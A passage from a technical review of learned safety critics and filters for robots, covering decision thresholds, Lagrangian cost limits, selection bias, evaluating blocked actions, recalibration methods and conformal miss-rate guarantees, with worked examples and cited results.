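A critic could output 0.15 for the corridor or for a familiar staircase where the robot falls 15% of the time. The robot should avoid the staircase, but it could cross the corridor slowly or ask a person to inspect it. The robot needs more than this one number to choose between these responses.

Some systems therefore keep the two quantities separate. SEVI has one trigger for high risk and another for thin data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) measures the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment and sets a separate threshold for it, so that the filter can react to unfamiliar hazards. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* puts the caution into the filter's switching rule and adjusts that rule based on observed errors.

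Other methods combine the estimate and its uncertainty into one value. *UNIQ*, a reinforcement learning method that trains an agent only on recorded data, makes its value estimates more conservative in states with little data and less so in well-covered ones. A policy that learns from a penalty needs a single quantity to reduce. An ensemble can provide the mean plus k standard deviations for that purpose and still give the filter the mean and standard deviation separately.

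## How forecast errors become constraint violations

A forecast error causes a violation only if it changes what the agent does, so its effect depends on how the agent uses the critic. A safety filter compares each forecast with a threshold, a Lagrangian method compares the average estimated cost with a limit, and some agents use the critic to narrow a list of candidate actions.

### When a filter should block an action

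Suppose blocking an action costs B, in lost time or reward, and a violation costs L. If the filter passes an action whose violation probability is p, the expected loss is pL. If it blocks the action, the loss is B. Blocking is therefore better when pL is greater than B, or

p > B / L

Forecasters call this ratio the cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits the decision model behind the ratio to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent. That user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. A delivery robot has the same threshold if a stop takes 30 seconds and cleaning up after a spill takes five minutes. If the violation causes a loss of 500 minutes instead, the threshold is 0.001.

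This rule assumes that blocking an action removes the risk, but a walking robot that stops abruptly may fall anyway. If the fallback action has a violation probability of p′, blocking is worthwhile only when p − p′ is greater than B/L. If B/L is 0.1, the filter should pass an action with a risk of 0.15 when the fallback's risk is 0.08. The filters in SQRL and Recovery RL compare only the proposed action's forecast with the threshold.

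The rule also requires the real probability of a violation given the forecast. Users may instead compare the forecast itself with the ratio, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls taking the forecast "at face value". *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out that users naturally do this because they don't know the real probability. Taking the forecast at face value is harmless if the forecast is calibrated.

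### A threshold of 0.1 and a critic that is ten times too low

Critic D from the earlier comparison forecasts 0.03 for 200 cases with a real risk of 0.30, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 never blocks anything. The table gives the losses over the same 10,000 cases, with a loss of 1 for each violation and 0.1 for each block, assuming that blocking always prevents the violation.

| Forecaster | Actions blocked | Violations | Total loss |
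|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Critic C | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Critic D | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 0 | 10 |

*GenCast* uses relative economic value, which is 0 for a constant forecast based on the base rate and 1 for a perfect forecast. Critic C scores (100 − 60) / (100 − 10), or 0.44, and D scores 0, although D's Brier skill score is positive. For a user with a ratio between 0.004 and 0.03, C and D are equally valuable because both filters block the same 200 actions.

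A forecast error adds to a filter's loss only when the forecast and the real probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss is then L × |p − B/L|. For D, this is 0.20 in each of the 200 dangerous cases, or 40 in total, which is the difference between its loss and C's. At the same threshold, a forecast of 0.5 for a real risk of 0.9 adds no loss.

Training on a good score doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) explains that minimising a strictly proper score leads to the best decisions in principle. In practice, limited data and model capacity leave some errors, and the training doesn't account for where errors do the most harm to decisions.

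A tester can look for such errors by comparing the loss the forecasts imply with the actual loss, as *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) does for weather-dependent decisions. D's forecasts imply about 10 violations and a loss of 10, but the actual loss is 100. C's forecasts imply a loss of 59, close to the actual loss of 60. The tester must also consider the actual loss itself, because a critic that always outputs the base rate has no gap between the two losses but prevents no violations.

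The engineer can also leave the forecasts unchanged and lower the threshold, for example from 0.1 to 0.02 for D. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that finds the best threshold for each user, which makes calibrating the forecasts unnecessary. Finding such a threshold requires records of what happens when the robot takes actions that the new threshold would block.

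### A cost limit that the agent meets only on paper

A Lagrangian method has no threshold for individual actions. It adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, typically with a rule such as

λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (cost estimate − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment and d is the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and the critic's estimates are always 60% of the true cost.

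| True cost | Critic's estimate | Correct change in λ | Actual change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | −5η | −13η |
| 35 | 21 | +10η | −4η |
| 41.7 | 25 | +16.7η | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | +25η | +5η |

λ stops changing when the estimate is 25, which happens at a true cost of about 42. The training records then show an agent exactly at its limit, while its real cost is two-thirds above it. Between 25 and 42, λ moves in the wrong direction.

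When Wu and colleagues removed the upward correction from their cost estimates, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned to meet the limit. This fits the explanation, but the corrected estimate also guides the policy directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong λ.

The training program could instead set λ from the average cost of recent episodes, so that λ keeps rising until the agent's real cost falls to 25. The policy still uses the critic's forecasts to choose which actions to avoid, but a uniform error in those forecasts no longer affects the agent's final cost. If the critic forecasts 60% of every cost, λ settles at a value two-thirds higher than it would with an accurate critic, and the penalty is the same.

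Uneven errors are harder to correct. Suppose 30 of the agent's cost comes from hazards the critic recognises and 12 comes from a hazard it misses. To bring the total down to the limit of 25, raising λ has to cut the cost of the recognised hazards to 13. The agent then meets its limit by being too careful around some hazards while ignoring another. If the missed hazard alone costs more than 25, λ can keep rising without bringing the agent within its limit.

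Observed costs are also noisy when violations are rare. Suppose the limit is one violation per 100 episodes, the agent is exactly at the limit, and the program updates λ after every 100 episodes. About 37% of these batches contain no violation, which lowers λ, and about 26% contain two or more, which raises it. Unlike the critic's bias, these errors cancel out over many updates. The episodes must be run with the current policy, so methods that learn mainly from stored experience may have to run extra episodes.

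### Choosing from 100 candidates

A critic's forecasts can be accurate for most actions but wrong for the ones the agent chooses. This matters for agents like FOCAL, which use predicted reward to choose among the actions the critic accepts.

Suppose an agent has 100 candidate actions, 5 of them dangerous. The critic passes every safe action and misses each dangerous one with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. On average, 95 safe actions and 1 dangerous action pass, so an agent that chose among them at random would take a dangerous action about 1% of the time.

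If the dangerous actions earn the most reward, the agent takes one whenever at least one passes. The probability of this is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The problem gets worse with more candidates, even though the critic is just as accurate.

| Candidates | Dangerous candidates | Dangerous share of accepted actions | Chance of choosing a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 67% |
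| 400 | 20 | 1% | 99% |

With 100 candidate actions, the miss rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.2% to reduce the chance of choosing a dangerous one to 1%.

Independent errors are close to the worst case. Dangerous actions often resemble each other, so a critic that misses one is likely to miss the others. If it always misses either all five or none, the chance of choosing a dangerous action is 20%, still about 20 times the share of dangerous actions among accepted actions.

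Dangerous actions often earn more reward. In tasks with a speed limit, for instance, the robot earns reward for running fast. *Certified Safety Curation* uses a learned safety score to select recorded runs, then trains a policy to imitate them. In one speed-limit task, with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the selection still contained many unsafe runs. Keeping only the half of these runs with the highest reward raised the policy's average cost to 82, against a budget of 20.

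The effect also depends on how strongly the learner seeks reward. Plain imitation stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections that aimed for at most 40% unsafe runs. A method that aims for high reward went over budget on at least one selection for every navigation task, because seeking high reward picks out the unsafe runs that imitation averages with the safe ones.

### The winner's curse

Researchers call this problem the winner's curse, after auctions where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that it can occur even when a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated. They study decisions such as where to settle refugees, not reinforcement learning, but a policy can exploit a critic's errors in the same way.

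In one example, the outcome depends on the size of a treatment, which ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to 1 at a treatment of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a treatment of 1. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data has a mean squared error of only 0.003. Its highest prediction is 0.995, for a treatment of 1, so someone who trusts the model will choose that treatment and get an outcome of 0.

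Bastani and colleagues call this model well calibrated, which is true only on average. Under the stricter definition used for safety critics, it is badly calibrated at its highest prediction. But strict calibration doesn't prevent the winner's curse either. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the critic outputs 0.0104 for every action it accepts. If every dangerous action leads to a violation, the critic is perfectly calibrated for those actions, because 1 in 96 is dangerous. But the agent's safety depends on a different probability,

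P(violation | forecast = q, and the agent chooses the action)

which is 0.67. The agent chooses by reward, and reward carries information about danger that the critic's output leaves out.

Random noise makes the lowest of several estimates too low, but a second critic trained on separate data would usually expose this error. Bastani and colleagues show that this check misses other errors. Suppose a refugee's job prospects depend only on a personal characteristic x and are the same in towns A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data therefore contain little information about the effect of x in A. A regression that penalises large coefficients then predicts that x matters half as much in A as in B. As a result, it predicts that people with a low x would gain from being sent to A, although the real gain is zero. A second model trained on similar data makes the same mistake.

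They also simulated placing 1,000 refugees in 43 locations, using models trained on 33,000 earlier cases. They built the simulation so that no assignment could improve average employment. A model of the type used in a published refugee-matching study still predicted a gain of about 60%. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains, which were also false.

No comparable experiment on safety critics has measured how much of their error comes from selection. A tester can include this error by checking forecasts for the actions the agent takes, as Keswani and colleagues did for FOCAL, because checking all the candidate actions would miss it.

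Another precaution is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, choose policies by their predicted improvement and by how clearly a later test is likely to confirm it. The policy whose improvement is likely to be confirmed most clearly differs only slightly from the original. For a robot, the equivalent would be to change the policy in small steps and measure the real violation rate after each one.

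### An accurate score and an unsafe swimmer

*Certified Safety Curation* directly compares a scorer's test results with the behaviour of the resulting policy. The scorer learns from pairs of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer. Its accuracy is the share of new pairs it orders correctly. Each new pair has one clip from the safest quarter of the data and one from the least safe quarter, so these pairs are easier to order than random ones.

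| Task | Scorer's accuracy | Policy's average cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.996 | 58.9 | 20 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.798 | 19.3 | 25 |

Among the nine tasks in this comparison, the policy for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, exceeded its budget by the most, even though test accuracy on that task was almost perfect. CarGoal2, in which a car drives to a goal past hazards, had the lowest accuracy, but its policy stayed within budget. The Swimmer figure of 58.9 is very imprecise because results varied greatly between training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±62.

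The scorer doesn't seem to be the main cause. Only 14.5% of the runs it selected for Swimmer were unsafe, below the 25% target. A policy trained only on runs that were truly within budget also failed, with an average cost of 37. Training on a larger selection from the same scorer gave an average cost of about 15, which suggests that the imitating policy had too little data. Because the scorer selects training data and never blocks an action, these results are evidence about imitation, not safety filters.

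A policy trained with exact cost information can also behave unsafely. In another experiment, the learned score determined how much weight each recorded action received in training. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the resulting policy had an average cost of about 0, against a budget of 20. When the exact cost of each step replaced the learned score, the average cost was 235, and with exact future costs it was 297. On a four-legged robot, the average cost was 0 with the learned score, 169 with exact step costs and 251 with exact future costs.

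The paper's explanation is that safety often depends on a whole sequence of actions, and weighting actions individually breaks up that sequence. Suppose a fifth of the recorded runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time at each step. Then 76% of the recorded actions are safe. A policy that imitates this mixture step by step completes 20 steps without an unsafe action only 0.4% of the time, although just over 20% of the recorded runs do. Selecting whole safe runs to imitate avoids this problem.

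### Predicting failure without preventing it

Unlike a scorer, a filter or recovery policy interrupts the agent. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate predictions of failure make such interruptions useful. The agents were language models that completed multi-step tasks, and the critic was a smaller language model trained to predict whether a run would fail. On new tasks, the critic's area under the ROC curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

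The experiment tested two types of intervention, each with the critic's raw forecasts and with forecasts adjusted to improve calibration. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed. HotPotQA consists of questions that require several facts, GAIA of varied tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld of simulated household tasks.

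| Task and agent | No critic | Undo, raw | Undo, adjusted | Warn, raw | Warn, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

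On HotPotQA, the critic lowered MiniMax's performance by about 26 percentage points even in the best version. The largest gain in the main results was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. That gain was not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.014) after correcting for the four versions tested. The adjusted forecasts were still poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 to 0.15, so the experiment provides little evidence about what good calibration would achieve.

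Vasudev and colleagues explain the results as a balance between runs that the intervention rescues and runs that it ruins. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with it. (Here d is not a cost limit.) The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when

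p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot test on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate p was about 0.89, the chance r of rescuing a bad run was about 0.12, and the chance d of ruining a good run was about 0.56. Although the intervention was much more likely to ruin a good run than to rescue a bad one, it helped overall because there were so few good runs. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.82, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. For an agent that fails one run in a thousand, d would have to be about a thousand times smaller than r for the intervention to help.

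The formula only counts runs, so it must be right if the rates are. MiniMax's success rate clearly dropped, but the published counts can't account for the size of the drop. For HotPotQA and GAIA together, they show 61 rescued runs and 62 ruined ones, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The paper also gives MiniMax's ratio of disruption to recovery as 7.3 to 1, while the rates in its table give 2.9 to 1.

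Nearly all the damage in the study came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. One agent immediately knew which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic triggered an intervention and the agent started searching. The search set off further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 3.3% of HotPotQA runs without the critic and in 46.1% with it.

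The timing of the interventions also mattered less than one would expect from such an accurate critic. Qwen completed 51% of HotPotQA tasks when the critic triggered interventions, and 49% when they came at random at the same rate. Even intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. The critic learned from the final result of each run, so it predicts failure but not whether an intervention would help.

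A robot's safety filter has the same weakness if its fallback is dangerous. If the robot can always stop safely, an unnecessary block does little more than waste time, but a robot halfway through a jump may be safer if the filter doesn't intervene.

### Heeded warnings and missing evidence

A cost critic's correct warning can look like a false alarm because the robot's safety filter is designed to prevent the violation that the critic predicts. Meteorologists don't have this problem when they check tornado warnings, because a warning doesn't stop the tornado.

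Suppose critic C controls a filter with a threshold of 0.1, and blocking always prevents the violation. Of the 200 actions it flags, 60 would have ended in a violation, but the robot's records contain none of these violations because the filter blocked the actions.

| | Violation recorded | No violation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags the action | 0 | 200 |
| Critic passes the action | 40 | 9,760 |

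A tester who takes these records literally finds a hit rate of zero, 200 false alarms, and a Peirce skill score of −0.02, although the critic's real score is 0.59. A perfect critic would also appear to have no skill, since its records would contain 100 alarms and no violations.

The records can also damage the critic if the training program labels the 200 blocked actions as safe, because the critic then learns to lower its forecasts for them. The filter starts passing these actions, and violations return. The program should attach the outcome to the fallback action that the robot carried out and leave the blocked action unlabeled. This avoids training the critic on false labels but gives it no new evidence about the blocked actions.

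### Ways to find out what would have happened

A tester with a simulator can let a blocked action through, as in the earlier calibration test. If the tester saves the complete state at each alarm, they can also run the fallback action from the same point. The two runs measure p and p′, so they show whether the block reduced the risk. Running the flagged action once from each of the 200 saved states would produce about 60 violations without harming anything. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and it may leave out hazards that cause real accidents, such as a slippery floor or a loose cable.

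One run with the intervention and one without it are enough for an average over many states but not for judging a single state. In Vasudev and colleagues' study, Qwen's matched runs on one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks included 11 ruined runs and 7 rescued ones. The study also reports that picking the better of two completed runs would raise Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. If both of those runs took place without the critic, about 11 tasks in 100 would change from success to failure between them by chance, and about 11 would change from failure to success. Most of the apparently ruined and rescued runs in that set could therefore be random. Several runs of each kind from each saved state would separate the effect of the intervention from this variation.

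Without a simulator, the tester can record the critic's forecasts with the filter switched off. This fills in all four cells of the table, but the robot commits the 60 violations that the filter would have prevented. The forecasts may also not apply to this test, because the critic may be predicting costs with the filter on. A human supervisor can make the test safer, but whenever the supervisor steps in, the tester can't observe whether a violation would have occurred.

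A compromise is to let a small, random share of the flagged actions through and give each of them more weight. If the filter releases one in ten, about 20 flagged actions go ahead and about 6 end in a violation. Multiplying the number of violations by ten gives an estimate that averages the correct 60, with a standard error of about 24.

| Method | Extra real violations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
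| Rollouts from saved states | 0 | The simulator may miss real hazards |
| Recording with the filter off | 60 | The forecast may assume that the filter is on |
| Releasing one flagged action in ten | 6 | The estimate is imprecise |

Bastani and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting when the chance of each decision is known, because it is correct on average even if the predictive model is wrong. In their refugee simulation, the estimates were too noisy to use, partly because there were 43 possible locations. The noise is more manageable for a filter, which can only pass or block an action. But nobody should release actions at random if one of them could kill someone, so the records will contain no evidence about the most dangerous actions.

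Filling that gap with a learned model that predicts what each blocked action would have done brings back the winner's curse, because the model has the least data about the actions that the filter always blocks. If the model makes the same errors as the critic, its predictions will agree with the critic's wrong forecasts.

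## Recalibration and error guarantees

An engineer with reliable records of the outcomes that followed a critic's forecasts can correct the forecasts without retraining the critic. The simplest methods fit a rule that converts each output into a new probability. Critic D from the earlier comparison, whose forecasts are about ten times too low, illustrates what these rules can and can't fix.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

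Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature T. It converts a forecast q to log-odds, divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability:

new log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)) / T

A temperature T above 1 moves every forecast towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. The engineer picks T using cases that the critic didn't train on. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses the T with the best logarithmic score, and *Know What You Don't Know* mentions the Brier score as an alternative.

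For D's 10,000 cases, a T of about 1.53 gives the best logarithmic score. D's forecast of 0.03 has log-odds of −3.48. Dividing by 1.53 gives −2.27, or a probability of 0.093.

| | 200 dangerous cases | 9,800 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Observed violation rate | 0.30 | 0.0041 |
| Critic D | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.093 | 0.0060 |
| After adding 2.47 to the log-odds | 0.27 | 0.0047 |
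| After isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.0041 |

The corrected forecasts for the dangerous cases are still three times too low, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 still blocks none of those cases. A temperature of 4.1 would correct the forecast of 0.03, but the forecast of 0.0004 would need a temperature of 1.4. Adding a constant to the log-odds works much better here. Logistic calibration, one of seven methods that Mao and colleagues tried on their safety predictors, fits both a constant and a scaling factor.

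Rebalanced training data cause the same kind of error. If half the training cases are unsafe but the real base rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0.5 should become 0.001. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it divides the log-odds, which are zero at 0.5. Subtracting about 6.9 from the log-odds gives 0.001.

Isotonic regression, which the CORP method uses to draw reliability diagrams, can also correct forecasts by replacing each one with the fitted violation rate of its group. It can fix a distortion of any shape, as long as the forecasts rank cases correctly by risk.

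Neither method makes the critic better at distinguishing violations from safe cases. Temperature scaling keeps every pair of cases in the same order, while isotonic regression either does the same or gives both cases the same forecast. D's chance of ranking a violation above a safe case stays at 0.79 after either correction.

Both methods also need violations in the held-out data. If there are none, isotonic regression changes every forecast to 0. Temperature scaling pushes them all toward 0 if they start below 0.5, because the logarithmic score keeps improving as T approaches zero. Even with some violations, isotonic regression outputs exactly 0 for every case ranked below the lowest-ranked violation. If that group has n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate, about 3/n, is a safer forecast than 0.

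### Bellman calibration

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression usually need the final outcome of each run. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a correction that needs only single recorded steps. The name refers to the Bellman equation, the general form of the equation that trains a safety critic. A predictor v of future reward is Bellman calibrated if

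E[R + γv(S′) − v(S) | v(S)] = 0

where S is the present state, S′ the next state and R the reward in between. Among states with the same predicted value, the one-step errors must average zero. They don't have to be zero in every state.

For a safety critic, a cost replaces the reward, and the future drops out after a violation:

E[c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′) | Q(s, a) = q] = q

The correction has four steps:

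1. Sort the recorded steps into groups by the critic's original output.
2. Calculate a target for each step from its observed cost and the current forecast for the next step's group.
3. Replace each group's forecast with its average target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the same groups, until the forecasts settle.

Suppose a critic has only two outputs, 0.01 and 0.05, and γ is 0.99. After a step with the low output, the next output is low 98% of the time and high 2%. After a step with the high output, a violation occurs 1% of the time, the next output is low 19%, and it is high again 80%.

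| Passes | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.0107 | 0.0515 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.098 |
| 500 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

The first pass changes the forecasts by about 0.001, although both are 0.07 below their final values. van der Laan and Kallus's error bound allows for small one-step errors that add up:

value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (Bellman calibration error + information loss)

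Errors here are root-mean-square averages. C is 1 if the distribution of states in the data stays the same over time, and larger if the policy drifts towards states that are rare in the data. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 100.

The information loss is the error of the best possible forecast based only on the critic's original output. The correction can't reduce it, because a glass door and a reflection that share an original forecast of 0.05 will also share a corrected forecast.

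This loss can also spread to earlier states. Suppose a corridor always leads to the glass door, where the real risk is 0.09. Without discounting, a Bellman-calibrated forecast for the corridor is 0.05, because that is the next group's forecast, but rollouts from the corridor would end in a violation 9% of the time. Bellman calibration is therefore weaker than ordinary calibration, and a tester still needs some complete rollouts.

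If violations are so rare that the recorded steps contain none, each pass shrinks the forecasts towards zero. The bound on the Bellman calibration error includes a sampling term proportional to √((B/n) ln(n/B)) for B groups and n recorded steps. Ignoring an unspecified constant factor, this term is 0.083 with 10 groups and 10,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 170 million steps. Real errors may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that forecasts near 0.001 are accurate. It also doesn't cover γ = 1, the setting in which a safety critic's output is a plain violation probability.

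The experiments tested predictors of reward. In a simulation where training had stopped too early, the correction reduced the mean squared error by about 20%. In another, the rewards changed after training on 2,000 steps, and recalibrating on 100 new steps reduced the error by 37%.

The gains were smaller for a better-trained network on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The Bellman calibration error fell by 21%, but the error in predicting each policy's overall return fell by only about 2%. These figures are for a version van der Laan and Kallus recommend, which uses isotonic regression once to choose the groups and then keeps them fixed. Repeating the regression at every pass could make the results worse.

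### Two robot predictors before and after correction

Two studies tested ordinary recalibration on predictors of robot safety. Neither used a cost critic from constrained reinforcement learning, and neither predicted a rare event.

Mao and colleagues chose whichever of their seven correction methods gave the lowest calibration error on held-out data. The table shows results for a network that predicts directly from camera images whether a car will be safe a given number of frames later. The car is either a simulated racing car or a small physical one, the Donkey Car.

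| Car | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.227 | 0.131 |
| Racing car | 120 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.271 | 0.107 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.240 | 0.127 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Donkey Car | 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 | 0.245 | 0.129 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.268 | 0.216 |

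Correction reduced the calibration error at every horizon, but on the physical car more error remained at longer horizons. The Brier scores are less trustworthy. At 120 frames, the racing car's score fell by 0.164, which is more than its whole calibration error of 0.135. That is possible only if binning missed some of the miscalibration. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the same network has an ECE of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, here 0.55, so these two figures can't describe the same forecasts.

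Mao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and don't report the natural base rate. A well-calibrated forecast has a Brier score of at most ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate, so if the corrected score of 0.107 is right, the less common outcome makes up at least 12% of the racing car's cases.

They also put a limit on the remaining error. They divide held-out cases into bins of equal size, repeatedly draw random samples from each bin, and record the gap between the average forecast and the observed safety rate. The limit is the gap that 95% of the samples stay within. It averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car, and it held for 96% to 99% of test samples. Limits of this size are useful when the chance of a violation is 40%, but if the forecast is 0.01 plus or minus 0.09, an engineer can hardly tell whether the risk is above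 a threshold of 0.05.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* predicts whether a simulated robot arm will collide. In one training run, evaluated on 1,000 examples, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079 and the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052. The scaling did not change how the examples were ranked, so the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.887.

Collisions occurred in 11.4% of these examples, partly because the failures came from a deliberately under-trained policy. Always forecasting 11.4% would give a Brier score of 0.101. Relative to that baseline, the correction raised the Brier skill score from 0.08 to 0.22 by changing one number. Some of the remaining ECE is probably noise, since even a perfectly calibrated predictor could have an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 in a test this small. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of the same size would contain about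 one collision, too few to choose a temperature.

### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal calibration sets the filter's threshold without changing the critic's forecasts. The engineer collects n unsafe actions not used in training and records the critic's danger score for each. To limit the miss rate to δ, the engineer calculates k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and sets the threshold at the kth lowest score. The filter blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold.

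The guarantee follows from how a new unsafe action ranks among the n old ones. If it comes from the same source as they do, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The filter passes it only if it takes one of the lowest k places, so the probability of passing it is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

The scores don't have to be probabilities. Temperature scaling would move the scores and the threshold together, so the filter would block the same actions. Because k must be at least 1, the engineer needs at least 49 unsafe actions for δ = 0.02 and 999 for δ = 0.001.

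The guarantee holds even for a useless critic. If the scores are random, a threshold that catches 98% of unsafe actions also refuses about 98% of safe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrated a milder version of this problem with a simulated ball in a maze. A planner pushes the ball towards a goal, and a filter can make the ball brake instead. A block sits in a random place and is visible only in the camera images.

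Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that summarise the images differently. The first uses the planner's own summary, which a network learned without safety labels. The second uses a summary from a network trained for planning and safety together, and the third uses one from a separate network trained only on safety labels. For each filter, they set the threshold with 598 unsafe actions, one per episode, and δ = 0.02, so the threshold was the 11th lowest score.

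| Filter's input | Unsafe actions passed | Unsafe actions passed, block only | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's summary | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Joint summary | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters miss about 2% of unsafe actions, but the separate network blocks only about half as many safe actions as the other two. With it, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The planner touched a wall in 6% of episodes with the separate network, 1% or fewer with either of the other filters, and 37% with no filter.

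The guarantee covers the average over all unsafe actions, so a filter can meet it while performing poorly on one kind. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's summary classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair, because the summary left out the block. It still met the overall limit, since most unsafe actions involved walls.

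Limiting the miss rate also doesn't limit violations. If a robot proposes 100 unsafe actions and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%. Refusing an action helps only if the fallback is safe. Braking, as the fallback, was safe in all 2,500 simulations that Mootz and colleagues checked.

The guarantee also covers only the quantity the engineer calibrated. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) calibrate a measure of how closely a scene resembles a failure, then apply the resulting threshold to a hazard critic that predicts the worst future value of that measure. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the critic's own errors, which they assume are small.

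### Filters that change the cases they meet

The ranking argument requires the old and new unsafe actions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. In the maze study, the unsafe actions came from random pushes, while the deployed filter checks actions chosen by a planner. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

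The difference could be large. The filter with the planner's summary missed 15.3% of the unsafe actions caused by the block. If the block caused half of the planner's unsafe proposals, the overall miss rate would be at least 7.6%, almost four times the limit. A planner that optimises for reward may also tend to propose the unsafe actions that the critic misses, as in the earlier example with 100 candidates.

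Switching on the filter changes the source of the data again. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter changes the robot's executed actions and therefore the states it visits. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies cruise control in cars, adds that adjusting the filter with a newly calibrated value changes the distribution of episodes, so the engineer needs fresh calibration data or another way to bound the change.

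One remedy is to repeat the calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) collects new data with the current threshold, uses it to calculate a new threshold, and moves only part of the way towards it. The aim is to reach a threshold that produces the same data it was calibrated on. For a safety filter, every round would need new unsafe actions.

Another approach is to freeze the filter and test the whole system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the filtered policy from N fresh starting states and counts the k runs that fail. The probability of a safe run then has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If no runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Testing the whole system this way avoids the mismatch between calibration and deployment, provided the starting states are representative and nobody changes the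 filter afterwards.

### Adaptive conformal methods

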